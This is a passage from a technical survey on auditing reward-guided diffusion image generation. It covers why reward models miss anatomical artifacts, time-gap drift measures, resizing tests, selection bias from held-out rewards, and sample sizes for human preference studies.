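| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |

Guessing would give 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.035 for rewards that never tie. HPSv2 is therefore no better than guessing at this task, and the Aesthetic Score is probably worse. An audit that used only these two could show stable or rising scores while extra limbs became more common in the pictures. ImageReward is more useful, especially when averaged over hundreds of images, but it still scored the flawed picture higher in almost a third of the pairs.

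Adding more scorers does not necessarily solve this. Let $r^*$ be the true quality of an image and $r_1,\dots,r_k$ the available scores. Sargood and colleagues use the decomposition

$$\mathrm{Var}(r^*) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r^*\mid r_1,\dots,r_k]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r^*\mid r_1,\dots,r_k)\big].$$

The last term is the variation in quality that no combination of the scores captures. If no score changes when a hand gains a sixth finger, a weighted sum of them won't change either. The paper also shows that one image can beat another on every available reward and still have lower true quality.

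Hong and colleagues' remedy was ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with an automatically optimized prompt for detecting unrealistic artifacts in images. They built it with only about 200 labelled images, and it reached an accuracy of 0.80 on the pairs. None of the original training rewards meaningfully raised the ArtifactReward score. However, ArtifactReward targets visible structural errors, and the test does not establish whether it would detect a fine adversarial texture.

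The benchmark results are more mixed than the artifacts suggest. Training with HPSv2 raised the smaller model's realism score on WISE from 0.355 to 0.452 but lowered the larger model's from 0.547 to 0.475. A reward known to miss some flaws can still improve a weak model because it detects that model's ordinary errors.

### Checks that need no second reward

An auditor can also ask whether a sample still looks like something the diffusion process would produce. Park and colleagues train a small network, called a time predictor, to look at a noisy image and identify the denoising step it came from. Its training images are real ones to which the ordinary noising process has added noise. During guided sampling, they compare its answer $\hat t(x_t)$ with the actual step:

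$$\text{time gap} = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|\hat t(x_t)-t\big|.$$

When guidance pushes a sample away from the noisy images expected at step $t$, the sample may look as if it belongs to another step. The time gap measures this mismatch without a reward model, a prompt or a human rater.

To test it, Park and colleagues deliberately damaged the sampling of small CIFAR-10 images by adding random noise of size $\sigma$ at every step.

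| Added noise $\sigma$ | Time gap | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 43.0 | 78.9 |
| 0.1 | 104.1 | 193.6 |
| 0.2 | 229.6 | 351.4 |
| 0.3 | 274.0 | 410.1 |

The time gap and FID rose together, but a network trained to recognize noise levels should detect extra noise better than other kinds of damage. A sample with garish colours or a missing subject can carry exactly the right amount of noise at every step, so the time gap may miss it.

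The measure is also less informative once the gap is small, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Their method uses the time predictor's gradient to push samples back towards the expected step. At $\sigma = 0.05$, this correction improved FID from 78.9 to 62.5 but reduced the time gap only from 43.0 to 42.1. At $\sigma = 0.1$, raising the correction strength from 1 to 2 reduced the gap from 41.8 to 39.0 but worsened FID from 120.9 to 132.6.

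Averaging over all steps can hide late drift. If the predicted time is off by 20 steps at each of the last five of 100 steps, the time gap rises by only 1. Reporting the gap separately for each step would help. So would comparing it with the gap for real images with the correct amount of noise, because on CIFAR-10 the predictor is inaccurate near pure noise even for undamaged samples. The check also needs the intermediate images, so it doesn't work on a finished image alone.

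Park and colleagues also added their correction to DAS with the Aesthetic Score as the target. The reward rose from 7.95 to 9.09 and the time gap fell from 90.0 to 28.8. The smaller gap is weak evidence of less drift, because the correction follows the gradient of the network that measures the gap. It is also weak evidence that people would prefer the pictures.

Other checks fail in different ways. $P(z)$, the indicator of improbable noise, can flag a natural picture, CMMD can miss a fault in fine texture, and reward sharpness can miss a smooth bias towards saturated colours.

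A quick test for fragile patterns is to shrink each finished image slightly, enlarge it again and recompute the target reward. Unguided images will lose some reward too, so the test measures how much more the guided ones lose. A large extra loss suggests that the reward depended on fine detail, either an adversarial pattern or legitimate texture that the resizing blurred. The test misses errors of colour and content, which survive resizing. It is also not useful if the sampler averaged the reward over resized copies during guidance, because any remaining pattern will already have survived resizing.

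### When a held-out reward stops being held out

A reward used to choose the guidance scale is no longer held out. Suppose an experimenter tries ten guidance scales and reports the ImageReward score of the one that scores highest on it. If all ten settings were equally good and their mean scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best score would be about 0.08 too high on average. A larger test set reduces this error, but selection would still tend to favor settings that benefit from ImageReward's biases.

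Early stopping applies more optimization pressure when it acts on each image separately. A noise optimizer that runs for 50 steps and keeps the version with the highest ImageReward is doing best-of-50 selection on every image, although the gain is smaller than for 50 independent images because neighbouring versions are similar. Early stopping can be a good remedy, as it was for the learned schedules, but the score used to choose the stopping point cannot also be used to measure how well it worked.

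Sargood and colleagues' experiment shows how hard the separation is in practice. They combined HPSv2, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP into one reward and treated the score from Skywork-VL-Reward, a large vision-language model, as the true quality. When fitted to 32 labelled values per class–prompt pair, the combination had an average reward gap of 1.27 from the ideal tilted distribution, compared with 2.57 for the best single reward. But for each pair and method, they chose the guidance strength that gave the smallest energy distance (a measure of difference between two sets of samples) to reference images that Skywork had scored. They list choosing the strength without such references as an open problem. Their combination still had the lowest average distance when every method used the same fixed strengths, which partly answers the concern about this selection.

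The same applies to any check that becomes part of the method. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino) uses a small set of trusted examples to learn when to trust, ignore or even invert a reward model's signal, so testing the method requires new examples. After adding ArtifactReward to their training, Hong and colleagues properly judged the results on separate benchmarks, where the smaller model's realism under HPSv2 rose from 0.452 to 0.576.

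### A practical audit

A sound audit uses one reward to steer the sampler, a second to choose the guidance scale and stopping point, and a third only after the settings are final. The auditor should split the prompts the same way, because settings tuned on one set of prompts may suit only that set. For a sampler steered by HPSv2, the auditor could use ImageReward to choose the settings, and the final automatic checks could include an object detector for content, an artifact detector for structure and DINOv2 distances for general appearance. The auditor should report every scorer's results at every guidance scale, including results that showed no problem, along with the reference line from unguided images.

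Averages can hide rare but severe failures, so the auditor should also look at individual images. The most suspicious are those whose target reward rose most and whose held-out score fell most compared with their unguided counterparts. These images are useful for diagnosis, but the human comparison should use a random sample, since images chosen because the two scores disagree would exaggerate the failure rate.

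For that comparison, raters see the guided and unguided images side by side at full size, in random order and without the method's name or any scores. They judge naturalness before seeing the prompt and then judge how well each image matches it, as in the proposed comparison of guidance with selection. When the target reward has risen, a loss of naturalness suggests a different fault from a worse match to the prompt.

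| More natural | Better match to the prompt | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | No difference | Drift away from natural images |
| No difference | Unguided | A natural picture that neglects the prompt |
| No difference | No difference | A false gain, perhaps from a pattern too faint to see |
| Guided, or no difference | Guided | A real improvement |

In the third case, the resizing test can help to show whether the extra reward depends on fine detail.

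To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 60% preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 independent comparisons by raters. For a 55% preference, it needs nearly 800. Ten people's answers about one pair of images are not ten independent comparisons, so it is better to have raters judge images from more prompts than to collect more opinions about the same few images.
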